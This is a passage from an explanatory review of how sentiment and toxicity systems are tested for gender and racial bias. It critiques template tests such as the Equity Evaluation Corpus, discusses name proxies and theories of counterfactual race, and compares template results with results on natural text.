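Even if a list of names were perfectly matched, it would be unclear which people the results describe. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, argue that whether a name can validly represent a group depends on what the researcher wants to know. How a person identifies, how they were raised and how others perceive them can all differ. Names are best suited to studying perception, but even the perception of a name varies by place. Nicola and Andrea, for example, are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany.

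As evidence that names reveal identity poorly, they cite a study that compared software's predictions from names with how nearly 20,000 social science authors described themselves. The software misclassified 55% to 75% of authors who were Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African, but less than 10% of white, Chinese or Korean authors. In Gaddis's birth records, only 19% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that was more common among children of Black mothers than of white mothers. Most had names like Joshua or Kayla, which many white mothers also chose.

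A race difference on the EEC applies to sentences with distinctively Black names, not to sentences about Black people in general. A system can't react to the race of someone called Joshua if nothing in the text signals it.

Gautam and colleagues judge uses of names by the claims that researchers make. They consider it acceptable to study what a model associates with a name, but unacceptable to draw conclusions about real people's identities from their names alone. They consider using invented people to study gender or racial bias, as the EEC does, only "marginally acceptable" because it reinforces the idea that identity can be inferred from a name, though it doesn't compromise anyone's autonomy or dignity.

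### Naming the group outright

A tester can avoid names by writing "a Black man" and "a white man", but English speakers seldom mention that someone is white. Linguists call a group unmarked when people treat it as the default and don't name it. Naming such a group makes a sentence odd, and a system may react to the oddness.

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, found this problem and many others when they inspected four sets of paired sentences, which did not include the EEC. Two of the sets, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, test whether a language model prefers stereotyped sentences, and crowdworkers wrote much of their content. Researchers wrote the other two, the pronoun tests WinoBias and Winogender. Four of the paper's authors drew up a list of pitfalls and checked all 120 Winogender tests and 100 tests from each of the other sets. The table shows the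 estimated share of tests with no pitfalls, and the share with none or only basic errors, such as typos and inconsistent wording.

| Test set | No pitfalls | None or only basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, world knowledge needed | 22% | 28% |
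| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Correcting the basic errors would make few of the tests valid. The paper's title refers to a StereoSet item that is labelled as a test of racial stereotypes but opens with a remark about liking "Norweigan salmon" and continues with sentences about an exchange student. Other items compare groups that aren't alternatives to each other. In CrowS-Pairs, the inspectors found "poor" swapped with "white" 18 times and "Jew" with "white" 12 times. Some swaps produced phrases that hardly anyone would write, such as "little white Drew".

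A single pitfall of any kind was enough to fail a test, and many of the pitfalls concern stereotypes, which a sentiment test doesn't need to contain. The EEC's fixed templates and matched word pairs also prevent many of the problems in the crowdsourced sets. But Blodgett and colleagues count the use of names as a pitfall too. In one CrowS-Pairs example, the first prisoner to see his new cell is named either "Julius" or "Tom", and nobody had tested whether readers associate the two names with different races. The EEC's race test uses names, which avoids unnatural phrases like "the white man" but introduces the problems of class, rarity and age.

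In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues responded to this criticism by leaving the majority group unnamed. Their German test compares a conversation with *dem Türken* ("the Turk") with a conversation with *ihm* ("him"). Both sentences sound natural, but the swap changes both the group and whether a nationality is mentioned at all. Adding a description can itself affect scores. In the Reddit study of disability, even "a person without a disability" lowered them.

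A third sentence would help, such as one about a conversation with *dem Schweden* ("the Swede"). In an invented example, a system that predicts star ratings gives averages of 3.4 for "him", 3.2 for "the Swede" and 3.1 for "the Turk". The rating drops by 0.3 stars from "him" to "the Turk", but 0.2 of that drop also occurs with another foreign nationality, so only 0.1 is specific to Turks.

Nouns for men and women raise similar difficulties. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn against replacing "boy" with "woman", "lady" or "sister", which also change the person's age, the formality of the language and the person's relationship to the writer, respectively. The EEC's pairs avoid these obvious mismatches. But replacing "my wife" with "my husband", or "my girlfriend" with "my boyfriend", also changes the writer's likely gender in the opposite direction, from man to woman. This matters because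 the 2018 systems had learned to predict the writer's feelings. These two pairs supply 288 of the 1,584 gender comparisons.

### "The same person, but of another race"

All these controls seem to rely on the idea that race would be left over once class, age and everything else were equal. The computer scientist Judea Pearl endorsed a similar idea when he took up a court's definition of employment discrimination, quoted in a Phenomenal World essay (2019). The court asked whether the employer would have acted differently if the employee had been of another race and everything else the same.

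Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. Her objection concerns what race is, whereas the usual one is that nobody can change a person's race to see what happens. On the view she defends, social practices and meanings make up racial categories. People sort one another by skin color and ancestry, but these traits would have little significance without a history of unequal treatment and the expectations that grew out of it. If inequality is part of what race is, then a change that leaves out all the inequality is not a change of race in the relevant sense.

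The objection also applies to methods that let other traits change. Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness allows a driver of another race to have a car of another color, but it still treats race as a separate variable that causes the other traits. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) describes the critics' complaint that such models reduce race to something like skin type.

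Many social scientists reply that they don't need to change a person's race, only what a decision-maker believes it to be, for instance by putting another name on a résumé. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) challenges this reply with a story about a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman waving a stick and moving her lips, either with a pointed hat and warts or without them. Her movements are identical, but viewers see a witch casting a spell in the first version and a woman talking to herself in the second, because believing that she is a witch changes what her actions appear to be.

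They argue that race works in the same way. Suppose a prosecutor reads that a Black man and a white man both have no previous arrests. If the prosecutor believes that Black people are more likely to be arrested, the clean record is more surprising for the Black man, so the same fact doesn't make the two cases equivalent. The standard way to write the effect of perceived race is

$$E\big[Y_i(D=b,\;X=x)-Y_i(D=w,\;X=x)\big],$$

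where $Y_i$ is the outcome in case $i$, $D$ is the perceived race (Black or white), $X$ is the other information and $E$ is the average over cases. In an EEC test, $Y$ would be the score, $D$ the race that the name signals and $X$ the rest of the sentence. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replace this with

$$E\big[Y_i(D=b\;\;DX=bx)-Y_i(D=w\;\;DX=wx)\big].$$

$bx$ stands for the information as it appears when it concerns a Black person, and $wx$ for the same information about a white person. They leave out the comma to show that race and the other information are not two separate inputs. They compare this to reading the word "effect", which we don't understand by adding the meaning of "e" to that of "ffect".

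How well this describes software depends on the system. A simple word-count system adds one fixed amount for "Latoya" and another for "irritating", so the two inputs are separate. A network like BERT represents each word in light of the words around it, so "irritating" can have different representations in sentences about Latoya and Heather. The objection can also apply to gender. "This woman has two children" and "this man has two children" state the same fact, but people have different expectations of mothers and fathers, and their writing reflects those expectations.

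The objection also affects which differences between names a tester should remove. Crabtree and colleagues describe two ways to see the link between Black names and lower class. It could be a flaw in the signal, in which case researchers should look for names that differ in race but suggest the same class. Or assumptions about class could be part of how racial discrimination works, in which case matching the names on class removes some of what the researchers wanted to measure. The number of tokens in a name, by contrast, is not part of what race means to people, though it may reflect whose names are common in models' training text.

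### Claiming only an effect of the signal

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends audit studies on the grounds that the experimenter changes a signal of race, without claiming that anyone can change race by itself. Changing the name on a résumé can reveal racial discrimination because employers treat names as information about race. Weinberger argues that this account is compatible with race being socially constructed, and that researchers can run the test without first settling what race is.

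This defence suits template tests better than the one based on perception. It is unclear what it would mean for a sentiment system to believe that Latoya is Black, but anyone can replace "Latoya" with "Heather" and compare the scores. The difference is a causal effect of the name on the score, whichever theory of race is correct.

Weinberger's defence of the résumé experiment requires a convincing argument that the names differ only in what they reveal about race. The surveys on class and the experiments on tokens put that in doubt, so a tester who hasn't ruled out these other explanations can claim only an effect of the names. That effect doesn't extend to people whose names don't signal their race, or to other ways race shapes a text. Weinberger notes that earlier discrimination can leave a job applicant with fewer qualifications, which changing the name on a finished résumé won't reveal.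 Similarly, swapping names in a fixed sentence can't show how a system handles the different events and wording that may appear in real texts about different groups.

A better-controlled experiment is not enough to show that an effect is discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, meaning that the word both describes an action and judges it. She argues that deciding whether something is discriminatory requires an understanding of what the categories mean in a society and a moral theory of how people in them should be treated. Weinberger also accepts that whether a name counts as a signal for race depends partly on social facts and moral judgments. If replacing "Heather" with "Latoya" lowers a valence score by 0.02, the experiment establishes that difference, but calling it racial bias also requires a reason to think that the two sentences should have received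 the same score.

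## Should both sentences in a pair get the same score?

Kiritchenko and Mohammad built their test on the hypothesis that a system should rate an emotion as equally intense whichever gender or race the sentence mentions. Equal scores are plainly wrong for some pairs of texts. Whether "She feels angry" and "He feels angry" should get the same score depends on what the score is meant to measure.

### Swaps that change the meaning

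Prabhakaran and colleagues treat "I hate Rihanna" and "I hate Justin Timberlake" as equivalent, so a toxicity model that gives them 0.69 and 0.90 looks faulty. But they also give a counterexample, "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which should get very different sentiment scores because the judgment depends entirely on the name. They argue that trends over a large and varied set of sentences still reveal bias. That is reasonable if the exceptions are rare or shift scores in different directions, but not if a name adds the same relevant information to most of the sentences, because averaging won't remove a consistent effect.

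Ordinary words for groups can cause the same problem. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". People use only the first as an insult, so a toxicity classifier should score it higher. The researchers call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group, because the classifier may learn to give the insult a low toxicity score.

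The risk is greater when developers use swapped sentences as training data. In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) changes several words at once because changing only one can produce oddities such as a statue of Vishnu in a church. Each new sentence keeps the original's label. One example turns "He is a polite white man" into "She is a rude black woman". A sentiment system trained to give both the same label would learn to ignore the difference between polite and rude.

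### Training a classifier to score pairs equally

Garg and colleagues wanted to require equal scores only where they were appropriate. They reasoned that asymmetric pairs, whose scores should differ, are rarer among non-toxic comments. If a comment is toxic only because it attacks one group, substituting almost any other group makes it non-toxic. A comment that is already non-toxic usually stays so after the substitution, though there are exceptions, such as changing "black power" to "white power".

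Their training method, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty for unequal scores. A classifier first computes a number *g(x)* for text *x*, called a logit, and then converts it to a probability *f(x)*. If *J* is the usual penalty for getting the label *y* wrong and Φ(*x*) is the set of swapped versions of *x*, training minimizes

$$\sum_{x} J\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{x}\operatorname*{mean}_{x'\in\Phi(x)}\big|g(x)-g(x')\big|.$$

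A larger λ increases the penalty for scoring a pair unequally. The researchers tried the method on all comments and on non-toxic comments only. They also tried simply adding swapped copies to the training data. The table shows the average gap between the scores of a comment and its swapped versions.

| Training | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments, identity terms not used in training |
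|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Swapped copies added | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1, non-toxic comments only | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

Logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for the identity terms it used, but had little effect on other terms. Accuracy on the general test set hardly changed.

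Restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments, however, did not preserve the gap on toxic comments, which still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The model had learned to represent all the identity terms in nearly the same way, so it could no longer tell them apart in any comment. With λ = 5, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterpart, compared with none of the 20, so asymmetry explains about a third of the new errors.

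The same restriction would be hard to apply to sentiment. Garg and colleagues expect asymmetric pairs in sentiment analysis too, but they don't expect a label to separate those pairs from the rest as neatly as "non-toxic" does.

### Choosing the exceptions by likelihood or by vote

In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) require equal scores only if the swapped sentence is at least as likely as the original according to GPT-2. In a hateful post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, "Hispanics" is a plausible replacement but "women" is not. On posts from the social network Gab, their classifier had an F1 score of 73.3, the same as without fairness training, while requiring equal scores only for non-hateful posts lowered it to 70.0. Their method also reduced the gap on template sentences from 1.99 to 0.87 in logits,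 while the other restriction barely changed it.

This rule would work poorly in a sentiment test. Suppose GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "He feels furious" than to "She feels furious". The rule then requires equal scores if the tester starts from the "she" sentence, but not if the tester starts from the "he" sentence. It would also permit unequal scores because the language model reflects the same stereotype. Davani and colleagues didn't propose the rule for this purpose. They name sentiment analysis as a task in which words for social groups play no special role, a more optimistic view than that of Garg and colleagues.

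Another approach is to ask people. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, showed crowdworkers pairs of online comments and asked whether a moderator should treat them alike. The majority said yes for 97.5% of 240 pairs made by swapping words, and for 78.8% of a wider pool that included rewrites by language models. Many annotators rejected a pair in which "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" became "You Hindus…", because the second version can sound mocking.

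The answer also depends on who is asked. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) had 1,000 people judge 1,500 of the most disputed pairs from that project. The odds of accepting different treatment were 0.79 times as high for people whose education ended with high school as for those with a bachelor's degree. They were also 0.68 times as high for pairs that differed in gender as for pairs that differed in race. The gender result offers some support for equal treatment in gender tests, but both studies asked about deleting comments. Someone who would object to deleting only one of two comments might still think that one sounds angrier. Dorner and colleagues warn that agreement could be much lower for tasks other than toxicity.

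### "She feels angry" and "He feels angry"

The argument for equal scores is that both sentences describe the same emotion. The word "angry" describes how the person feels, and the pronoun only identifies the person. A system that scores the sentence 0.04 higher for "she" is adding something the writer did not say. Even if women and men differed in how often they get angry, that would not matter here, because the writer has already stated that this person is angry.

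The argument against equal scores is that words of degree often depend on a comparison group. A tall woman is usually shorter than a tall man, and a reader who knows this will estimate their heights differently. "Angry" might work in the same way. If people call a man angry only when his anger is strong, but call a woman angry at the first sign of irritation, the word indicates different amounts of anger, and an accurate reader would allow for that. It is hard to guess which sentence should score higher, though, because a reader who thinks that women seldom get angry might conclude that this one has a serious reason.

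Psychology gives this argument some support. Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite a 2002 book by the psychologist Stephanie Shields for the stereotype that women are more emotional. The 1976 experiment described earlier, in which viewers saw anger or fear in the same baby depending on its supposed sex, is more direct evidence that gender affects how people read emotion. But the viewers had to work out what the baby felt, while "He feels angry" names the emotion. The experiment also tested which emotion people saw, not how strong they thought it was. It is therefore better evidence about sentences that don't name an emotion, such as "My son told us all about the recent serious events", than about "My son feels furious".

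If readers rate the two sentences differently, whether a system should reproduce that difference depends on its purpose. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, distinguish descriptive tests, which concern the world as it is, from normative ones, which concern how it should be. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on treating all groups the same. More than half didn't specify whether the aim was descriptive or normative.

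The same ambiguity affects a sentiment score. If the score should predict how angry the sentence will sound to readers, a system that ignores readers' stereotypes is inaccurate. Copying a false stereotype is an error, however, if the score should estimate how angry the person actually is. A company that uses the score to decide whose complaint to answer first might want equal treatment even if the stereotype were true on average.

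*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models should treat groups the same unless there is a relevant factual difference or a history of underrepresentation. Under this sensible default, anyone who wants a system to score "she" and "he" differently has to show that the difference is real, and the same applies to race. A reader who rates "Latoya feels irritated" as angrier than "Heather feels irritated" may only be applying the stereotype that the test is meant to detect.

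### No correct scores to settle the question

The EEC cannot show which view is right, because nobody has given its sentences correct scores. Readers did score the competition's tweets. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, collected ratings that later became training data for the 2018 emotion tasks. They told annotators not to "over-think the answer" and to let instinct guide them. This is a reasonable way to collect first impressions, but it does nothing to keep stereotypes out of the ratings.

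The competition rewarded systems for matching such ratings, while the EEC counted any consistent difference between groups as bias. If annotators rate otherwise identical texts differently depending on the gender of the person mentioned, no system can score perfectly on both. It is unknown whether annotators do this. The tweets differ in many other ways, so a link between words for men and high anger scores could mean only that the tweets mentioning men were angrier.

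A direct check would have people rate the EEC sentences, with each person seeing only one version of a pair so that the comparison isn't obvious. It would need many ratings. In the 2017 procedure, each tweet appeared in eight groups of four, and three people judged each group, which gives 24 judgments per tweet. On the scale from 0 to 1, a "most" counts as 1, a "least" as 0 and anything else as 0.5. For a tweet in the middle of the scale, with a one-in-four chance of each extreme, the standard error of the score is

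$$\sqrt{\frac{0.125}{24}}\approx 0.07.$$

The standard error of the difference between two sentences is then about 0.10, more than three times the largest average gap in the 2018 results, 0.03. Averaging over 100 independent pairs would reduce it to about 0.01. Even a precise estimate would show only what readers infer, not whether a system should infer the same.

### Whose feeling does the score describe?

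Systems in the competition had to score the writer's feeling. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez told annotators to rate the speaker's fear, not that of anyone else mentioned, and left the feelings of mentioned people for future work. However, most of the EEC templates describe someone else's feeling, and only one of the seven with emotion words directly states the writer's.

| Template | Whose feeling it describes |
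|---|---|
| [person] feels … | The person mentioned |
| The situation makes [person] feel … | The person mentioned |
| I made [person] feel … | The person mentioned |
| [person] found himself/herself in a … situation. | The person mentioned, by implication |
| [person] made me feel … | The writer |
| The conversation with [person] was … | The writer, by implication |
| [person] told us all about the recent … events. | Unclear |

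The first four templates account for 4,800 of the 8,400 sentences with emotion words. A system that followed the competition's instructions perfectly might give "This man feels furious" a low anger score, because the writer could be calm. A system that gives it a high score because of the word "furious" is rating the man's anger instead of the writer's.

Equal scores may still be right despite this mismatch. For "My son feels devastated", there is no obvious reason to expect the parent of a devastated son to be more or less sad than the parent of a devastated daughter. It is less clear that scores should be equal for the pairs of spouses and partners, which also change the writer's likely gender.

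### Systems that pass without measuring sentiment

Even where both sentences should get the same score, equal scores don't make a system good. A program that gives every sentence 0.5 passes the EEC perfectly, because the score difference in every pair is zero, but it can't detect sentiment or emotion.

A program that only counts opinion words can also pass the test perfectly, provided its word list contains none of the identity terms, though it measures sentiment nearly as badly. If its score is the share of opinion words that are positive, it gives 0 to "My son feels annoyed", "My son feels enraged" and even "My son never feels annoyed".

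The organizers' word-based baseline in the 2018 competition came close to this on race, since its scores hardly changed with the names. But Mohammad and colleagues report that its emotion scores had an average correlation of only 0.52 with the human ratings, compared with 0.80 for the winner. The baseline learned only from the training tweets and probably never saw many of the names. A name it never saw cannot affect its score, so the similar scores may reflect gaps in its vocabulary more than fairness. Training for equality can also make a system worse at its task, as it did when retrained language models wrote less relevant text.

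A tester should therefore report accuracy on real text alongside the score differences. The EEC also allows a simple check that needs no correct scores, because its emotion words vary in strength. An anger system should rate "enraged" above "annoyed". If that change raises the score by 0.30 and changing "son" to "daughter" raises it by 0.02, the system responds mainly to the emotion. If the first change raises it by only 0.03, a gender difference of 0.02 is large by comparison. (These numbers are invented.)

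Wang and colleagues built a similar safeguard into their own benchmarks. Half of the questions in each require the model to distinguish between groups, and the other half require it to treat them the same. On the first half, they calculate

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C},$$

where *A* is the number of correct answers, *B* the number that pick the wrong group and *C* the number that treat the groups as equal. A model that always answers "the same" gets 0, and one that guesses among the three options gets about 1/3. A second measure checks that the model distinguishes between groups only when it should. A sentiment test could likewise include pairs that ought to get different scores, such as the comparison with Hitler and Gandhi.

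### Which pairs can bear the assumption?

The EEC template "[person] made me feel [emotion word]" is one of those for which equal scores are easiest to justify. The writer states his or her own feeling, which is what the systems had to score, and the identity term only specifies who caused it. "Scared" already reports how the writer felt, even if a man may seem more threatening than a woman. The neutral templates are also suitable, since "I saw my aunt in the market" conveys no more about anyone's feelings than the same sentence about an uncle.

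Assuming that both sentences in a pair should get the same score is reasonable for "[person] feels [emotion word]" if the tester defines the score as the intensity that the words state. If the score is meant to capture what readers infer, equality is a prediction to check with human ratings. The assumption is harder to defend for the templates about "serious events" or a "gloomy situation", because they leave the reader to work out what the person felt. Pairs with famous names, or with group terms that are also used as insults, need a separate judgment for each sentence.

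When equal scores are justified, a difference means that at least one score is wrong, but it doesn't show which. A system that gives the daughter's sentence 0.74 for sadness and the son's 0.70 may be overrating her sadness, underrating his, or misjudging both.

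## Do template results agree with results on naturally occurring text?

A tester can use naturally occurring text to check for bias in three ways. The first, which is closest to a template test, is to swap the identity term in a real sentence and compare the two scores. This shows whether a difference seen in "My son feels devastated" also appears in longer, messier sentences. The second is to compare a system's results on unaltered texts about women with its results on unaltered texts about men. The third is to group texts by who wrote them and check whether the system makes more mistakes with some writers than with others. Only the first method measures the same thing as the EEC, so a system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another without the results contradicting each other.

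### Swapping words in real sentences

In their tests, Prabhakaran and colleagues put the names of controversial public figures into real comments. They used 1,000 comments of at most 50 words from each of four sources. They replaced pronouns rather than names because if a comment already contains a name, the rest of its wording may reflect that name's cultural associations.

Their sentiment model's average score range was widest in replies to public figures on Facebook (0.42) and narrowest in replies to politicians there (0.36), so the result depends partly on which texts the tester collects. The standard deviation across names was 0.07 to 0.08, or about 4% of the full scale. These figures show that changing the name in a real sentence can change the model's score, but because of how the names were chosen, they don't show whether the model favors a gender or race.

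Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, came closer to the EEC's gender test. They used 50,000 IMDB film reviews, half for training and half for testing. They made a male and a female version of each test review by putting every gendered word on a list into its male or female form. The lists ranged from 5 pairs of pronouns to 341 pairs of words. They trained 63 classifiers, one for each combination of seven pretrained networks and nine set-ups, and each classifier scored the reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

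Scores for the male and female versions differed significantly for 57 of the 63 classifiers. The male versions scored higher for 41 and the female versions for 16. But the differences were tiny, with a mean absolute difference of 0.002 to 0.017 depending on the classifier. A test on thousands of pairs can detect much smaller effects.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad suggested that the effects of many gendered words in a longer text could add up. In the film reviews, longer word lists usually produced larger differences, but even the list of 341 pairs never moved the average score by more than 0.017. The differences were probably small because a review contains plenty of other evidence of the writer's opinion. This would fit Prabhakaran and colleagues' finding that names shifted toxicity scores most in comments with few other signs of toxicity.

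Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias came from pretraining, because removing or balancing the gendered words in the film reviews used for training made little difference to its size. Their figures leave some doubt about whether pretraining also explains its direction. For the base version of RoBERTa, the signed difference favored male terms by 0.0016 to 0.0020 after ordinary training and was almost zero after training on balanced reviews. All the classifiers they list as having no significant difference were also trained on balanced reviews. The networks' general sensitivity to gendered words may come from pretraining, while the film reviews influence which gender benefits.

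### The same chatbot request under another name

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of users' names on ChatGPT's responses to real requests. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the researchers, who worked at its developer, OpenAI, sent users' requests to the models again with different names attached. They used 1.1 million English requests, six models and 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or a cover letter. Because the name identifies the user, swapping it changes the writer's apparent demographic group but not the text of the request.

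The researchers had GPT-4o compare the answers in each pair without telling it which name had produced which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Chatbot answers vary from one run to the next, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. If half of all answers to a request suggest engineering projects and half suggest teaching projects, whatever the name, the man will get engineering and the woman teaching in a quarter of the pairs, and the reverse will happen in another quarter. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this example.

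On randomly chosen requests, this net rate was below 0.1% for gender for every model. Requests to write stories produced the most stereotypes, at just over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and under 1% for the others. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of answers. People's ratings of 50 pairs correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 for gender but 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names, so the gender results are more trustworthy than those for race.

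The study didn't score sentiment, but some of its findings about stories concern emotion and tone. GPT-4o rated stories for users with female names as containing more of the characters' emotions in 52.1% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. It rated stories for users with male names as slightly darker in tone in 51.8%. Eloundou and colleagues treat such results as a proof of concept, because GPT-4o detected differences that people often didn't.

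Results from real requests can also depend on wording. In one request for five project ideas, the mix of teaching and engineering answers depended on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the mix was the same for both names.

### Real texts about two groups also differ in content

Comparing unaltered texts avoids artificial swaps, but people don't write the same things about women and men. Shi and Morstatter (2026), in *Gender Attribution in Causal Beliefs*, searched three full days of English-language tweets for statements that one thing caused another. VADER, the word-list tool, labelled tweets negative more often when they named a woman as the cause than when they named a man. People associated effects such as love, tears and anxiety more with women, and effects such as strength, inflation and war more with men.

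A sentiment system that scored every one of these tweets correctly could still give lower average scores to those about women. Write $f$ for the system's score, $y$ for the correct score and $e=f-y$ for the error, and use bars for averages over texts about women ($W$) and men ($M$). Then

$$\bar f_W-\bar f_M=(\bar y_W-\bar y_M)+(\bar e_W-\bar e_M).$$

The first bracket is the difference in content and the second is the difference in errors. In an invented example, a system's average valence scores are 0.46 for women and 0.53 for men, and the correct averages are 0.48 and 0.52. Content then accounts for 0.04 of the 0.07 gap, and errors account for 0.03. If both sentences in a template pair should get the same score, the test makes the first bracket zero by design. With real text, the tester needs correct scores to separate content from errors.

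Even with correct scores, the identity term may not be the cause of a difference in errors. If tweets about women contain more sarcasm, a system that misreads sarcasm will make more errors on them, and it would make just as many if every "she" were changed to "he".

### Templates and real comments on the same toxicity classifier

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) tested two versions of the Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, on both template sentences and real comments. The template set was the 77,000 short examples that Dixon and colleagues had made earlier. The real text was a new set of 1.8 million online comments rated for toxicity. Raters also marked which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of these comments, including indirect references such as "same-sex marriage" that a search for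 identity terms would miss.

Raters judged 8% of all the real comments toxic, but 14% of those that mentioned women, 15% of those that mentioned men and 28% of those that mentioned gay people. Because content can differ this much between groups, comparing average scores would be misleading. Borkan and colleagues used other measures instead, including the probability that a randomly chosen harmless text about a group gets a lower toxicity score than a randomly chosen toxic text from the rest of the data. A perfect classifier gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. The table shows the template results for five of the fifty identity terms.

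| Identity term | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The values were lower on real comments and varied more between groups, and Borkan and colleagues conclude that real data revealed more bias. Part of the drop may reflect harder text, since the templates are so simple that the classifier sorts most of them almost perfectly. The variation between groups is better evidence of bias, although comments about some groups may be harder to classify than others.

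The researchers also report that the groups with the worst template results had the worst results on real comments. This holds for gay people, but the match is incomplete. Comments that mentioned Black or Jewish people were also among those the classifier most often rated too toxic, yet on the templates "black" had a nearly perfect value and "Jewish" was not among the twenty worst terms. The templates did show a problem with "black" under a more sensitive measure. In the later version, harmless sentences with that word received higher toxicity scores than other harmless sentences about 82% of the time.

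The two tests also showed different amounts of improvement between the two versions. The developers had added harmless comments, mostly short ones, containing certain identity terms to the training data. Template results improved greatly for the terms that had scored worst, and results on real comments of under 100 characters improved for most groups. Results across comments of all lengths changed much less, though longer comments had shown less bias to begin with. A developer who looked only at the templates would have overestimated the update's effect.

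### Templates and Wikipedia sentences on GPT-2

On a different task, predicting pronouns, templates made bias look larger than natural text did. In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) measured how likely four sizes of GPT-2 were to continue a text about an occupation with "he" or "she". They used 17 templates, such as "The tailor said that", and sentences from Wikipedia, such as "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing professionally, where". The Wasserstein distance between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was 0.105 to 0.141 with the templates and 0.030 to 0.045 with the Wikipedia sentences.

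Much of the template result had little to do with occupations. The average gap between the two probabilities was 0.164 with the small version of GPT-2. Replacing the occupation with "person" lowered it only to 0.126, so most of the gap came from the model giving "he" a higher probability whoever the sentence was about. The gap also varied between templates, from 0.006 for "wanted that" to 0.266 for "drove because".

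But the size of the contrast with Wikipedia is uncertain. The gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" can be large only if the model gives at least one of them a high probability. After "wanted that", "he" was about twice as likely as "she", but both were unlikely, so the gap was tiny. An ending such as "where" may have the same effect. The Wikipedia sentences also weren't entirely natural, since the researchers shortened them, removed hints about the occupation and added the last word to make a pronoun likely to come next.

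Borkan and colleagues found less bias with templates than with naturally occurring text, while Alnegheimish and colleagues found more. Templates therefore don't consistently exaggerate or understate bias. A short sentence can give a language model so little context that it relies mostly on its default preference for "he". Short sentences can also be too easy to reveal a toxicity classifier's errors.

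### Errors on posts by men and women

Checking whether a system works equally well for different writers requires knowing who wrote each text and what they felt. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) uses data on both from TalkLife, a platform where people share their feelings and tag each post with a mood. The study covers 1.7 million posts by about 147,000 users who had given their gender as male or female. The 16 moods included lonely, furious, anxious and excited.

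The researchers tested three word-list tools, five neural-network packages, and nine language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They converted each output to positive, negative or neutral, so calling an angry post sad did not count as an error, but calling it happy did. The main measure was how often a system chose positive when the author's mood was negative, or the reverse.

The researchers fixed their analysis of the word-list tools and neural networks in advance. These systems made significantly more such errors on men's posts in all 18 combinations of system and sentiment, and in 115 of 144 combinations of system and mood. They never made significantly more on women's posts. The language models, which the researchers added later, showed the same pattern.

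To show what this could do to a study of public mood, Smirnov and colleagues imagine two groups in which equally many people feel some emotion. If a system misses a share $e$ of women's posts and a share $e+\Delta$ of men's, it will report more of the emotion among women than among men by a factor of

$$\hat{k}=\frac{1-e}{1-(e+\Delta)}-1.$$

Averaged over the systems, this was 24% for excited, 16% for lonely, 5% for angry and 4% for annoyed. These figures compare a group of only women with a group of only men, and the distortion is smaller for mixed groups. If a system detects 60% of women's posts and 50% of men's, the formula gives 20%. But if one group is 60% women and the other is 40% women, the system will detect 56% of the first group's posts and 54% of the second's, and the formula gives less than 4%.

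The source of the errors is unclear. Smirnov and colleagues suspected that they came from the people who label training data, so they looked at 1,001 descriptions of emotional events whose writers had stated their gender and the emotion they felt. The majority vote of five readers was wrong for 23.4% of the men's descriptions and 18.2% of the women's (p = 0.047). So human readers may also find men's emotions harder to identify, and men may put fewer clues to their feelings in their writing. In that case, even a system that treated the same words identically for everyone would make more errors on men's posts.

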